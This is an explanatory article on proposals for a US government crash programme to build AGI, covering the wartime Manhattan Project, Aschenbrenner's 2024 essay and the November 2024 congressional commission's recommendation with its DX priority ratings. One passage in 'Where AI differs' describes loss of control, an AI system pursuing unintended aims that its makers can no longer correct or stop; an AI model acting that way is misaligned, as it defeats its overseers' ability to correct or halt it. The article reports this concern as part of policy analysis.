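# Proposals for a US government "Manhattan Project" to build artificial general intelligence first

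## What a Manhattan Project for AI would mean, and what the wartime project was

A "Manhattan Project" for AI is a proposed crash programme in which the United States government would fund, direct or take over the building of artificial general intelligence, so as to build it before any rival state, especially China. The name comes from the secret programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress called for a "Manhattan Project-like program", according to the government-technology news site MeriTalk.

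Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Definitions vary, and the looser ones come close to describing superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. The commission's wording could mean either. The difference matters to a government racing to build AGI first, because a system that can do a competent engineer's work would bring different benefits and dangers from one that outperforms every engineer alive.

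Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic on a chip. Training a model means adjusting a very long list of numbers to improve the model's output. The finished numbers are called the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Frontier developers are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable models.

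### Five designs under one name

A "Manhattan Project" for AI could refer to several different government policies. In the mildest version, the government funds research and signs contracts with AI companies, which otherwise operate as before. A stronger version adds priority orders. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept orders needed for national defense and fill them first, so a favoured AI project could get chips and electrical equipment ahead of other buyers. In a consortium, several companies would pool researchers and compute under government direction but remain separate. A merged laboratory would put the best researchers and much of the country's compute into a single secret organization, which is probably what most people picture when they hear the name. Under nationalization, the state would take ownership or full control of the AI companies.

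Nobody has fixed the terms of any of these, so the table gives the most natural reading of each.

| Design | Who owns the models | Who decides on release | Who may know of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public funding and contracts | The companies | The companies, within the terms of the contract | The public, except for classified work |
| Priority orders for chips and power | The companies | The companies, unless the government attaches conditions | The public, though some orders may stay confidential |
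| Consortium under government direction | The member companies, jointly or separately | The members, with officials holding a veto or the last word | Members and cleared officials first, the public on release |
| Merged secret laboratory | The government, or a body that it charters | The government | People with a clearance and a need to know |
| Full nationalization | The state | The state | Whomever the state chooses to tell |

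A government can control a company through contracts, orders or a shareholding without owning it outright, which people in this debate call "soft" nationalization. Secrecy is a separate choice, since a state or private laboratory could publish everything or work entirely under classification. The wartime project mixed several of these arrangements. An Army officer commanded it and the Treasury paid for it, but private contractors built and ran many of its facilities.

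### The wartime project

The effort started slowly. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that a uranium chain reaction might make extremely powerful bombs possible and that Germany seemed to be working on it. Roosevelt set up a committee that October. According to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 2010), the Department of Energy's official history, no single later decision created the bomb project. The government committed itself in steps, and each step made the next one easier.

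The project sped up in 1942. In May its scientific leaders compared four ways of producing the uranium or plutonium for a bomb, could not tell which would work best, and recommended pursuing all four at once. The Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District in August. On 17 September it put Colonel Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen construction of the Pentagon, in command of the whole project, and six days later it promoted him to general. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico. On 28 December Roosevelt approved the full-scale production plants.

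Groves saved time by skipping steps. In November 1942 his committee dropped one of the four methods, the centrifuge, and moved the other three towards full-scale construction without the pilot plants that a manufacturer would normally build first. Gosling records that this led to intermittent shutdowns and endless troubleshooting once the full-scale plants started trial runs. That same autumn, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, began building the first experimental reactor under a university grandstand in the middle of the city without telling Groves or the supervising committee. When Groves found out, he and a group of scientists took several days to satisfy themselves that the danger was small. The reactor ran safely on 2 December, a day after Groves had told the chemical company DuPont to begin designing and building the production plant.

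Most of the project was construction work. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, Wellerstein (2013) found from a once-secret personnel report that the project employed 125,310 people at its peak in June 1944, with a couple of thousand at most at Los Alamos and its related sites. More people than that worked on the project overall, because workers kept leaving and being replaced. Construction at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington state, lost about a fifth of its workers every month. Wellerstein estimates that around half a million people, roughly one American in 250, had worked on the bomb by August 1945. The estimate assumes an average turnover rate and may double-count people who left and came back.

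Gosling puts the Manhattan Project's cost at about $2.2 billion by the end of the war. An official monthly table, which a reader named Stan Norris posted under Wellerstein's article, reaches $2.19 billion only in December 1946. Its figures through August 1945 add up to about $1.75 billion. Monthly spending peaked at $111 million in August 1944. Even the larger total was under 1 percent of what the United States spent on the war.

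Groves kept the project secret by compartmentalizing it. The Nuclear Museum says workers learned only what their own jobs required, and nobody could travel between sites without his permission. He had first wanted the Los Alamos scientists to be uniformed officers in a military laboratory, but Oppenheimer stressed that they had to be able to talk freely among themselves, according to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*. The scientists were allowed to hold weekly scientific meetings within the Los Alamos site. Almost no one else knew the project's purpose, and many employees found out what they had been making when the radio announced the bombing of Hiroshima.

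Gosling calls the project's secrecy a blessing in disguise, since it let Groves make decisions with little regard for peacetime politics and count on money for as long as the White House backed him. A critic could use the same facts to describe a programme that escaped outside scrutiny. *WWII Atom Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 Leaks* (Aftergood, 2014) traces several habits of later secret programmes to the project, including hidden budgets and minimal notice to Congress. The number in the title refers to the leak investigations that the project's security staff had to open, which suggests how hard it is to keep half a million people quiet.

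Building the plants required priority access to supplies as well as money, because factories across the country already had war orders. Wartime rules made manufacturers fill orders by priority rating, and the government rationed steel, copper and aluminium between programmes. According to the Manhattan District's own history (1947), officials deliberately kept the project's general rating level with other war construction to avoid drawing attention to it. That rating began at AA-3 in July 1942 and reached AA-1 only in July 1944. But from 26 September 1942, nine days after Groves took over, the District could assign a higher rating, AAA, to any order it could justify. By May 1944 the War Department and the manpower authorities had stated in writing that the project had priority over every other activity in the country. The District's historians thought the project could not have succeeded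 without this priority.

### The race with Germany

Two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and physicists who had fled Hitler realized that his government might use it to build a bomb. The fear peaked in mid-1942. That June, Compton warned that German atomic bombs could be falling on the United States in 1943. He had no intelligence to support the date, but assumed that German scientists knew what his own people knew.

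They knew a good deal of it, but their government had decided differently. The German work never got beyond the laboratory and had foundered by mid-1942, according to the notes to the official history in Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The American project began to speed up at about the same time.

The Allies were slow to learn that the German programme was going nowhere. British intelligence had concluded this by the end of 1943, but Groves replied in early 1944 that he could not accept the conclusion as final while any doubt remained. His caution was reasonable, because the British had failed to find a bomb project but had not proved that none existed. Houghton, in a doctoral dissertation on American atomic intelligence, notes that the Americans had believed Germany was significantly ahead of them. In November 1944 Alsos, a team of soldiers and scientists, captured German papers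 in Strasbourg that supported the British conclusion. Samuel Goudsmit, the team's scientific head, later called the evidence irrefutable, in a passage that the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes. He was less sure at the time, and Groves still wanted confirmation until Allied troops had seized the German laboratories and their staff in the spring of 1945.

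The project continued anyway. According to the monthly table, it spent about $530 million between December 1944 and August 1945, close to a third of its total spending up to then. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos once it was clear that there was no German bomb to deter, but the others stayed. Germany surrendered in May, and in August the United States dropped the bombs on Japan, which had no serious atomic programme.

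People who distrust races conclude from this history that a government can race against an opponent who isn't racing, and that the programme will not stop when the reason for it disappears. Both points seem historically right to me, but only with the qualification that nobody in Washington could have known the German position in 1942, and that wrongly assuming Germany was not building a bomb might have let Hitler get one first.

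### Soviet espionage and the Franck Report

Groves's security kept the bomb's secrets from Germany and Japan but not from the Soviet Union, an ally. The Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995) dates the first Soviet report of an Anglo-American bomb effort to September 1941, almost a year before the Manhattan District existed. The secrecy itself also drew attention. In April 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgii Flerov, wrote to Stalin because British and American journals had suddenly stopped printing papers on fission.

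The physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall and the machinist David Greenglass later worked at Los Alamos at the same time as Soviet sources, without knowing of each other. Fuchs passed on detailed design information. Most such sources acted from conviction, and many approached Soviet intelligence themselves, which made them hard to catch by watching for bribes or recruiters. The project's officials thought they had contained the espionage. Aftergood (2014), in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, found a page of the project's internal history, written in 1944, claiming that prompt action had kept any substantial amount of information from getting out.

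The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, and the device was virtually identical to the one the Americans had tested four years before. Houghton reports that the American consensus had put the earliest probable date at 1953. The Department of Energy estimates that spying brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months. Without those months, the test would have come in late 1950 or early 1951, still well ahead of the American forecast. Spying therefore explains only part of the surprise, unless it saved much more time than that minimum, and Soviet scientists and industry were better than Washington had assumed.

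A group of the project's own scientists had come much closer. On 1 June 1945 a government committee advised using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Scientists at the Chicago laboratory then formed a committee under the physicist James Franck, as the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017) relates, and ten days later they had a reply ready. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, took up in turn the ways in which the United States might hope to stay safe through its lead:

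- Secrecy would protect the country for a few years at most, because the basic physics was common knowledge and Russian scientists could retrace the American steps.
- A monopoly on uranium was unlikely to hold, since a country as large as the Soviet Union almost certainly had deposits of its own.
- Greater industrial power would yield more and better bombs, but no safety from a surprise attack. A rival who feared falling behind might even be tempted to strike first.

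The Franck Report warned that without an international agreement, the arms race would begin in earnest no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the atomic bomb. It estimated that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. It proposed showing the bomb to representatives of other countries in a desert or on a barren island, and then seeking international control. Even if control was hopeless, it argued, the United States should avoid using the bomb early, to delay the start of the race and build up its lead in the meantime.

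The government used the bomb on Hiroshima eight weeks later. The arms race followed, and the estimate of three or four years was almost exact, partly because of Soviet espionage. It is unclear whether a demonstration would have led to an agreement, and the report expressed only a hope that it would. The report assumed that mistrust was the only obstacle, and there was a great deal of mistrust between Washington and Moscow.

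### Where AI differs

In 1942 no company was trying to build an atomic bomb. Groves had to persuade DuPont to take part, and its managers resisted and thought mass-producing plutonium by 1945 was unlikely. The companies leading AI development already have the researchers, data centres and paying customers. A national project would begin by bargaining with these companies or taking something from them. It would also have to impose secrecy on a field whose products millions of people use and whose leading scientists are publicly known.

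A stolen AI model would also be easier to use than a stolen bomb design. Fuchs could hand over a design, but the Soviet Union still had to build an industry around it, and Wellerstein cites estimates that its project took some 600,000 people. Model weights are a computer file, and a thief who copies them needs only enough chips to run the model. The interval between theft and use could shrink from years to days, though the thief could still fall behind again, because the weights don't provide the skill or compute to train the next model.

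AI's behaviour is also harder to predict. The physicists of 1942 were unsure whether their reactor would work, but they had a theory that let them calculate the danger before they switched it on. AI developers have no comparable theory. A model's behaviour comes from training rather than from instructions written line by line, and developers learn much of what it will do by testing it, with no guarantee that the tests cover the situations that matter. Safety researchers worry most about loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend and they can no longer correct or stop it. A bomb could explode too early or fail to explode, but it had no aims of its own, and winning the race to build one meant possessing it.

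## Early arguments for a state AGI project, up to June 2024

Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, asked how anyone could tell when AGI research had reached the stage that atomic bomb research had reached by 1942, so that a Manhattan Project would be enough to finish the job. By then physicists knew roughly what a bomb required, and the US government could speed up the work by paying for several methods at once. Ten years earlier the same money would have achieved very little. Levin and Maas weren't recommending a Manhattan Project for AGI. They feared that governments would launch one as soon as it looked feasible, and they wanted researchers and policymakers to see that moment coming.

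### When money can buy speed

Levin and Maas say a field reaches a "runway", the last stretch of research, once scientists have made the main theoretical breakthroughs and can state the remaining questions clearly enough for engineers to take over. A government can then "sprint" by spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. Each of those cost about 0.4 percent of American GDP at its peak, or about $80 billion a year in the economy of 2020. A sprint might cut more than a decade of work to three and a half years, as with the Manhattan Project, or eight, as with Apollo. The scientists wouldn't have to gather at one remote site, since a state could secretly support private companies in many places.

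Levin and Maas give a bomb project in 1932 as an example of a sprint that starts too early. Even spending 40 percent of GDP would probably not have produced a bomb by 1935. Nobody had yet broken the problem into parts, such as enriching uranium or shaping the explosive charges, so officials wouldn't have known whom to pay for what. They say that a problem has a large "surface area" when many people can usefully work on it at once. If progress depends on one idea that only a few people are likely to have, a thousand extra researchers add little.

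They propose six signs that the surface area of AGI has grown large enough:

- Researchers can list sub-problems whose separate solutions would add up to AGI.
- They can predict how much performance a given amount of compute, data or training time will buy.
- Progress depends more on equipment, which money buys reliably, than on new discoveries.
- Several routes lead around each likely obstacle, and teams can try them side by side.
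- Experiments give results quickly.
- Companies or governments start to act as if they know the way, for example by raising far more money or by suddenly making their AI policy more nationalistic.

In 2020 Levin and Maas thought the field had probably not reached the runway. They relied mostly on the last sign. Five technology companies each spent over $10 billion a year on research and development, yet no AI laboratory had secured even a few billion a year. They left open two other possibilities. Scaling up models like GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year, might already be enough to reach AGI, in which case the runway had begun unnoticed. Or one cheap discovery might suddenly complete AGI, in which case a huge budget would never have been much use.

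Governments can also start a sprint to AGI too early. From 1983 to 1993 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, spent about $100 million a year pursuing something like AGI with only a primitive idea of what it would involve. Levin and Maas accept that most sprints may be premature, but they think even a premature one could set off a race. A government that believes it can sprint will assume that its rival can too, and may start first as a precaution. Countries that had been willing to cooperate on AI could quickly change their minds, and the hurry could make them careless about safety.

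Levin and Maas's assumption that private companies effectively could not spend on this scale has since failed. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that these four companies planned to invest about nine times the yearly cost of a sprint, though not all of it in AI. A state project would now need a justification other than a lack of private money.

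### The commission of 2021 and the calls of 2023

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in 2018 and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, asked mainly for money and coordination. Its final report of March 2021 called on the government to double its non-defence spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. It also called for a technology council in the White House under the vice president, armed forces ready to use AI by 2025, and a lead of at least two generations over China in microchips. The commission saw China as the main competitor but didn't propose a crash programme for AGI. Its plan comes closest to the mildest kind of "Manhattan Project", in which the government provides funding and contracts.

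After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, some people began arguing for state control of AI on safety grounds. In April 2023, the investor Ian Hogarth described in the Financial Times an "island" where researchers would build the most powerful AI inside a sealed and heavily guarded facility, while governments banned such work everywhere else. In August, Charles Jennings, who had run an AI company, argued in Politico that nationalization was the only way to control AI. In October, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a multinational consortium that would be the only body allowed to develop the most advanced systems.

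Most of these proposals called for a monopoly so that nobody would have to race. It would look much like a Manhattan Project, with guarded buildings and a single team, but speed would not be the aim. A project run by one of two rival countries can't remove the race this way, because the other country is still outside it.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner brought these arguments together in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay, to argue that the US should build AGI first. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves, and by his own account OpenAI had dismissed him that spring. Axios (2024), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, noted that the essay relies on a lot of speculation and that he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI, so he had a financial interest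 in the boom he was forecasting. People in Silicon Valley had talked about a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years, but according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), his essay made the idea mainstream.

In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner measures progress in factors of ten. The compute used to train leading models had been growing about threefold a year, and better algorithms had made that compute about three times as effective each year. Together, these gains come to roughly tenfold a year, or 10,000-fold over four years. Aschenbrenner estimated a gain of about 100,000-fold for the four years to the end of 2027. The extra factor of ten would be consistent with a training cluster costing $100 billion or more, which he called plausible, rather than the smaller one he called very likely. He also expected gains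 from "unhobbling", his term for changes that let models use abilities they already have, such as giving them tools.

A jump of about that size separated GPT-2 (2019), which he compares to a preschooler, from GPT-4 (2023), which he compares to a smart high-school student. He argues that another such jump would make it "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. He more or less treats this as AGI, although it is a narrower standard than matching people at nearly all cognitive tasks. He admits that companies are running out of internet text to train on, but expects them to find a way around this.

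The estimates behind the compute trend are decent. But to get from more compute to AGI, the forecast needs the comparison with schoolchildren, which doesn't measure anything. Two months later, Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the forecast depended on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner argues that AI would then take over AI research. He calculates that the chips of 2027 could run the equivalent of about 100 million human researchers. These AI researchers would have to share the compute for experiments, so he claims only a tenfold speedup from roughly a million times more research effort. That would still fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year, and he thinks superintelligence might follow within a year of AGI.

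He found an objection from his friend James Bradbury hard to dismiss. Tens of thousands of academics already work on machine learning but contribute little to the leading models, so adding AI researchers may help less than he hoped. In his slower scenario, the last parts of a researcher's job take another year or two to automate, the tenfold speedup starts in 2028, and superintelligence arrives by the end of the decade.

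### Why the state would step in

In *The Project*, the fourth chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner describes his main claim as a prediction that officials won't leave superintelligence to a start-up once they see that it could decide a war. He also thinks they would be right, and he devotes most of the chapter to explaining why.

Part of his case is that a chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, and wouldn't need the staff to cooperate because AI would have replaced most of them. Governments already hold weapons that could kill most of their citizens, but courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders have long kept them in check. He says the special boards of AI companies collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He doesn't name the case, but OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back within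 days.

He also doubts that companies would be careful enough. A company that slows down to study a warning sign loses ground to its competitors, so the companies would have to slow down together. Regulation might work if AI developed slowly, but he expects a year in which the situation changes every week and leaders have to decide on ambiguous evidence. He isn't confident that a government would handle this well, but he thinks start-ups would handle it worse.

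Aschenbrenner's strongest argument for a government project concerns theft, and he says that security alone might be enough to require one. *Lock Down the Labs* distinguishes model weights from "algorithmic secrets", the technical ideas behind a model. He argues that GPT-4's weights weren't worth much to China, but that the weights of an AI that could automate research would let China begin its own rapid advance to superintelligence. The ideas needed protection sooner, because companies were already developing the ones that AGI would use, and someone could pass on the most important in an hour's conversation. He thought that stealing them could be worth as much to China as having a computing cluster ten times larger.

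He believed private companies could stop ordinary industrial spying, as some trading firms do, but doubted they could withstand the full effort of Chinese intelligence. He cited an unnamed security expert who estimated that China could probably still steal the weights after a private crash effort, and that getting the chance below 10 percent would more or less require a government project. Only a state can threaten leakers with prison or vet staff as intensively as he wanted. His list of measures included data centres with no outside network connection, guards like those of a military base, and researchers working in rooms built for secret material.

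One expert's guess is weak support for such a large conclusion, though Aschenbrenner also cites a report on protecting model weights by RAND, a research organization that advises the US government. RAND's scale has five levels of security, and only the highest is meant to withstand the most determined efforts of the most capable states. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts most laboratories at level two or three and says that level five could take five years of research and development. On that estimate, a project that started from scratch in 2027 would be secure in 2032, two years after Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence. He knew that security would take years and wanted the work to begin at once, but a state that stepped in late would not have time to finish it.

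### How a lead would buy time for safety

Aschenbrenner links theft to safety in *The Free World Must Prevail*. With a two-year lead over China, he says, the United States could stop for six months at a critical moment or move much of its compute from building stronger systems to making them safe, but with a two-month lead it could not risk pausing even if its own tests suggested that the next system might be dangerous. A government project, he argues, would protect the lead by preventing theft and by pooling democratic countries' researchers and chips.

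Aschenbrenner thought China could catch up. The largest clusters would need enormous amounts of power, and in the previous decade China had added about as much generating capacity as the United States had in total. If it also stole algorithms, he thought, it could compete even with worse chips. He argued that a lead might be decisive, and compared a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the technological gap in the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition destroyed much of the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. He thought such a lead could even let a country find and disable its rival's nuclear weapons.

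He also didn't trust a treaty, because if a few months' lead in AI could bring permanent dominance, a country that cheated would gain almost everything. When the United States and the Soviet Union cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so neither would have gained much by secretly building a few more. He therefore wanted the United States to win first and negotiate afterwards. Once China could see that it would lose, the United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of AI, and China would accept limits on its own work.

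### How companies would join, and when

Aschenbrenner suggested that the government might work with AI companies as it does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, rather than send soldiers to take over OpenAI's offices. AI developers, the big cloud-computing companies and the state might form a joint venture, with the companies agreeing to merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his). A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. Close allies would contribute people and supply chains, as Britain did to the Manhattan Project.

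Aschenbrenner wanted more oversight than the wartime project had. Congress would have a role, and he suggests that the Senate confirm key officials. Companies could sell civilian uses once the most dangerous period was over. His chapter says that literal nationalization is possible but unnecessary, so Dubach overstates the plan in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* by calling it the largest peacetime nationalization in American history. Still, a company that can't refuse to merge or decide when to release its models has lost most of what ownership normally gives it.

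In this timetable, officials in Washington become frightened around 2026 or 2027 and start to ask whether the US needs an AGI Manhattan Project. Some form of the project exists by 2027 or 2028. AI speeds up its own development in 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence exists by 2030.

### Forecasts, values and the position in late 2026

Several of these premises are forecasts, and some of them could be checked by October 2026. The investment forecasts hold up well. In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, Aschenbrenner expected the largest training cluster of about 2026 to draw around one gigawatt. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026), Epoch AI put Colossus 2, the largest data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts. Aschenbrenner also expected worldwide AI investment of about $500 billion in 2026, and the four American companies alone plan to spend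 more than that, even if some of their money goes elsewhere.

He was probably too optimistic about revenue. He thought a company such as Google or Microsoft could plausibly be earning $100 billion a year from AI by about 2026. Axios reported in September 2026, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI was approaching $70 billion. That is a large increase from the roughly $2 billion a year OpenAI earned when he wrote, but it is below his figure, and he had been thinking of much larger companies.

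His predicted date for AGI is still more than a year away. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervise that work, and the figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models. The forecast looks much less eccentric than it did in 2024, but a model that leads a quarter of the work under supervision is still well short of replacing the researchers.

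Events in Washington have matched Aschenbrenner's forecast less closely. He expected the government to start asking in 2026 or 2027 whether it needed a Manhattan Project for AGI, but a congressional commission recommended a similar programme within six months of his essay. By early October 2026, however, the government had not merged any of the laboratories. In May President Trump had called off an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, and Axios (2026) reported that the government's future access to the best models remained unsettled. Dubach also scores the essay higher on computing and energy than on politics. Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to 2028, and he said the government would be late, so he could still be right.

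His warning that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months is hard to check. The period ended in June 2026, but the theft of an idea leaves little public evidence, and Chinese researchers may have made the same discoveries independently.

Other premises are value judgements that no event could confirm. Aschenbrenner thinks an elected government would be a safer owner of superintelligence than a company's chief executive, and an American-led coalition a better one than the Chinese Communist Party. He also accepts concentrating a great deal of power in Washington because he finds a Chinese victory or a company takeover more frightening. Plenty of readers will agree that Washington is preferable to Beijing but still object to giving it that much power.

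Calling the main claim descriptive doesn't settle these questions, because a government might well seize control of superintelligence, as Aschenbrenner predicts, and do it badly. He accepts this, and says that the project's competence may be the most important thing still undecided. But he also calls the project "the only sane one" of the options, a judgement that depends on his values as well as his forecasts.

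### If the lead is short

The safety argument requires the United States to have a long lead, know that it has one, and be willing to use up part of it, and none of these is guaranteed. A country with a two-year lead could pause for six months and still be 18 months ahead, but a country with a two-month lead would fall four months behind unless its rival paused too. With a short lead, the government running the project would face the same pressure to hurry that Aschenbrenner feared companies would face, and it would have fewer domestic competitors who might choose differently.

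Aschenbrenner himself says that a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety, and that even a narrow victory could bring the world close to destroying itself. In April 2026 the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank close to Trump, described the American lead over China as slight. The institute has a political interest in the subject, and "slight" doesn't specify a number of months. But if the institute is right, the United States doesn't have a large enough lead to make Aschenbrenner's project safer than a race between companies.

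The security needed to protect the lead would also shrink it by slowing research. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the slowdown would be large if the security were good enough to stop a state, and that it would affect safety research too. Aschenbrenner argues that American companies would still do better to work at 90 percent of their speed and keep an advantage than to lose all of it to theft. His argument holds if the slowdown is about a tenth and the security does prevent theft.

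The government also might not know how close its rivals were, just as Washington did not know how close Germany was to a bomb. A president who wrongly believed China was two months behind would refuse the pause as firmly as one who was right. Even a government that knew it was far ahead might find other reasons to continue, as the US government did during the war.

A lead still has value. If the United States falls behind a less careful rival, pausing won't make it safe, and slowing down alone might only leave the decision to that rival. Anthropic has since argued similarly that democracies must lead in AI and that their main task is to avoid squandering their advantage. But someone who accepts Aschenbrenner's premises and expects the lead to stay short could conclude that even a fragile treaty deserves more effort than he gave it.

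### The draft order of July 2024

Six weeks after the essay appeared, the Washington Post (2024) reported in *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch ‘Manhattan Projects’ for Defense* that Trump's political allies were drafting an executive order on AI. The draft, which the newspaper's reporters had seen, would start a series of "Manhattan Projects" to develop military technology. It would also have the government immediately review "unnecessary and burdensome regulations" and create "industry-led" agencies to evaluate AI models and protect them from foreign adversaries.

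A source told the newspaper that employees of the America First Policy Institute had worked on the draft. The institute replied that the draft was not its official position and that it did not coordinate with any campaign. Trump's campaign answered with an old statement that only Trump or his authorized staff could announce policy.

The draft, as the Post described it, has little in common with Aschenbrenner's project besides the name. He wanted the state to take charge of a single project to build AGI, while the draft describes several military technology projects and would give industry more freedom. The Post expected companies that already worked for the Pentagon, such as Anduril, Palantir and Scale, to benefit.

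Trump began deregulating AI by cancelling President Biden's executive order on it, according to the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), which directed federal agencies to let private companies lead. He later launched the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI. Officials compared it to Apollo but announced no new money, according to the Daily Herald.

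## The congressional commission's recommendation of November 2024

On 19 November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission sent its annual report to Congress, which it advises on how trade with China affects national security. The first of its main recommendations was a Manhattan Project for AGI.

### A commission that can only advise

Congress created the commission in October 2000. Michael Kuiken, one of its members, recalls in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that Congress was then debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization and permanent normal trade relations with the country. Congress approved both, but wanted someone to keep watch on China and the executive branch afterwards. The commission usually holds six hearings a year, each with a Republican and a Democrat as co-chairs, and then publishes a report.

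The Republican and Democratic leaders of the House and the Senate each choose three of the twelve members of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. According to the commission's *Commission Members*, Randall Schriver, a former Pentagon official, chaired it in 2026, and John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, reappointed him for a term that runs to the end of 2027. The work calls for knowledge of China, trade and defence, but members needn't know much about AI.

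The commission can't fund a programme or give orders to an agency, and Congress is free to ignore its advice. *Repealing PNTR, Eliminating De Minimis Among China Commission Recommendations*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, notes that lawmakers often don't act on the commission's proposals, which tend to be aggressive towards China. But the commission is well respected in Washington, according to Hyperdimensional's commentary on the report, *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*, which says the AGI recommendation immediately got the attention of AI policy researchers.

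The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* contains 32 recommendations, ten of which the commissioners chose as the most important. All 12 members voted to approve the report, but the vote doesn't show how strongly each of them felt about AGI, because it covered the whole document, including sections on Taiwan, the Middle East and unsafe toys.

### The wording and the contracts

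The commissioners asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring ...". They defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and said these systems "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". They then named two specific actions.

The first was "broad multiyear contracting authority" for the executive branch, along with funding, so that it could hire "leading artificial intelligence, cloud, and data center companies and others". Congress normally approves funding one year at a time, and an agency can't usually promise to pay for things that Congress hasn't yet funded. With multiyear authority, officials could sign a single contract for several years of research or computing. That would matter to a company deciding whether to build a data centre, which takes years to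 finish and longer to recover its cost. Congress would also lose some control, because if lawmakers lost faith in the project after two years, they might have to pay the companies for cancelling the rest of the contract.

The second was to have the defense secretary give a "DX Rating" to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem", so that the project would have national priority.

### How a DX rating works

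The Commerce Department uses the Defense Priorities and Allocations System to handle priority orders for most industrial goods under the Defense Production Act. Each order is rated DO or DX. DO orders take precedence over ordinary commercial orders, and DX orders, which the Pentagon reserves for programmes of the highest national urgency, take precedence over both. With a few exceptions, a company that normally sells the item must accept a rated order and rearrange its production if needed to deliver on time.

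Suppose a chip maker can finish 10,000 AI processors a month. In January it accepts a commercial order for 10,000 from a cloud company. In February it accepts a DO-rated order for 4,000 from a company that builds military radars. On 1 March a DX-rated order for 8,000 arrives from the AGI project. All three customers want their chips by 31 March, and the factory has not yet made any of the chips.

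| Order | Chips ordered | Shipped in March | Shipped in April | Shipped in May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DX: AGI project | 8,000 | 8,000 | 0 | 0 |
| DO: radar builder | 4,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Commercial: cloud company | 10,000 | 0 | 8,000 | 2,000 |

The AGI project gets all its chips on time, even though it ordered last. The radar builder gets half of its chips on time. The cloud company, which ordered first, gets nothing until April and receives its last 2,000 chips in May. It would also struggle to win damages for the delay, because the Act protects suppliers who break other contracts to fill a rated one.

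The delivery date matters too, because a supplier has to reshuffle its schedule only when it would otherwise miss a rated deadline. If the AGI project didn't need its chips until the end of June, the factory could ship all 4,000 radar chips and 6,000 of the commercial chips in March. It would finish the commercial order in April and the project's DX order in May, a month early.

The chip maker would have to pass the rating on to its suppliers, such as memory makers, and they would have to pass it on to theirs. But an American rating doesn't bind a foreign factory, and Taiwan is central to the world's supply of advanced chips. A project that relied on Taiwanese plants would have to pay for priority or negotiate with Taiwan to get it.

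The commission's phrase "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" is also very loose, whereas a rating applies to particular orders for an approved programme. Read narrowly, the phrase would cover only the AGI project's own purchases, but read broadly, it could give every large data centre DX priority for its chips and transformers. Orders from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would then all have the same rank, so none of the three would gain on the others. The buyers who lost out would be outside the AI industry, and would include some weapons makers. The Manhattan District's wartime arrangement was better because the District could use its top rating only for orders it could justify.

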